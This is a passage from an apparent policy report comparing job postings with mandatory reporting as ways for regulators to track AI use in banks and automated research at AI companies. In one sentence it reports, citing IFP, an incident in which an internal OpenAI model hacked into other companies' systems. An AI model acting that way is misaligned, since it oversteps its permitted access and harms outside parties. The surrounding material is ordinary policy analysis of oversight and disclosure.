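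Better data would not settle when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measures of AI use in their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits. CSET's workshop found that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a plateau can often explain the same evidence, because the first group sees a task that AI can't yet do as a temporary obstacle and the second sees it as a lasting one. Job postings won't resolve this dispute if more direct measures of AI research don't.

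### Authority, reliability and employers who know they are being watched

The risk from an AI system depends heavily on what it is allowed to do. Suppose two banks place identical advertisements for an engineer to improve a model that scores loan applications. An employee at one bank reads the score and makes the decision, while the other bank lets the model reject applicants automatically. The postings don't show this difference or how often either model is wrong. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep lists of the actions their AI systems may take with and without human approval. A bank could keep the same kind of list, which would show whether its model may reject applicants without an employee's approval.

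Postings also become less reliable once employers know that regulators use them. If AI postings attracted inspections, a bank could ask for "advanced analytics" instead of machine learning, or recruit through an agency that doesn't name the bank. If regulators gave firms credit for mentioning responsible AI, recruiters could paste a sentence about ethics into every advertisement, even for jobs unrelated to AI. After Ontario introduced its disclosure rule, large employers quickly added identical wording to thousands of postings.

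Regulators can make it harder for firms to mislead them with job postings by reading the duties instead of counting keywords, and by checking whether the people a firm hired do the work it advertised. The safest course is to attach no reward or penalty to the postings themselves, because an employer that expects only a few questions about a vacancy has little reason to disguise it.

### Reporting duties as an alternative

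A government could instead require firms to report how they use AI. For example, under the FSB's direct indicators, financial firms would list their AI uses by activity, type of AI and importance to the business, and supervisors would keep registers of critical AI services and their suppliers. Such reports would cover bought software, which postings miss, and show how many banks depend on the same supplier. Firms could also report how much a system decides without a person.

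Reporting takes considerable work for both firms and authorities. If a return took 20 hours to complete, 5,000 financial firms would spend 100,000 hours on each one. Limiting it to the 200 largest would cut that to 4,000 hours but leave out smaller firms. Reporting also needs definitions that everyone applies in the same way. The FSB found that when firms modify a supplier's model, some report it as the supplier's and others as their own. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to simple questions and a form that firms with little to report could complete quickly.

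Part of the debate over AI companies is whether a legal duty to share information would produce better information than cooperation does. CSET notes that voluntary disclosures are patchy and that companies may choose figures that help them attract investment. But some workshop participants with government experience said companies were willing to share information informally. A strict mandate could give company lawyers more control over what officials learn, and could write into law measures that soon go out of date.

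The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants AI companies to publish how their research employment and use of AI are changing, but opposes requiring this by law. It does support laws requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report serious incidents. Safety laws in California and New York already require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models hacked into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours.

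IFP is right that the case for mandatory reporting is stronger for incidents, since companies have the least reason to volunteer them. Its case against requiring data on research automation is less convincing, because a company under competitive pressure could stop publishing just as the figures became alarming. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules because of the dangers of faster progress. As a compromise, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures to governments in confidence, with governments perhaps seeing only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would also hide which company had gone furthest in automating research.

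Where firms must report their use of AI, job postings can help to check those reports. If a bank reports no AI in lending but advertised three times that year for engineers to build credit models, its supervisor can ask about those models. The bank may have cancelled the project or left a system out of its report.
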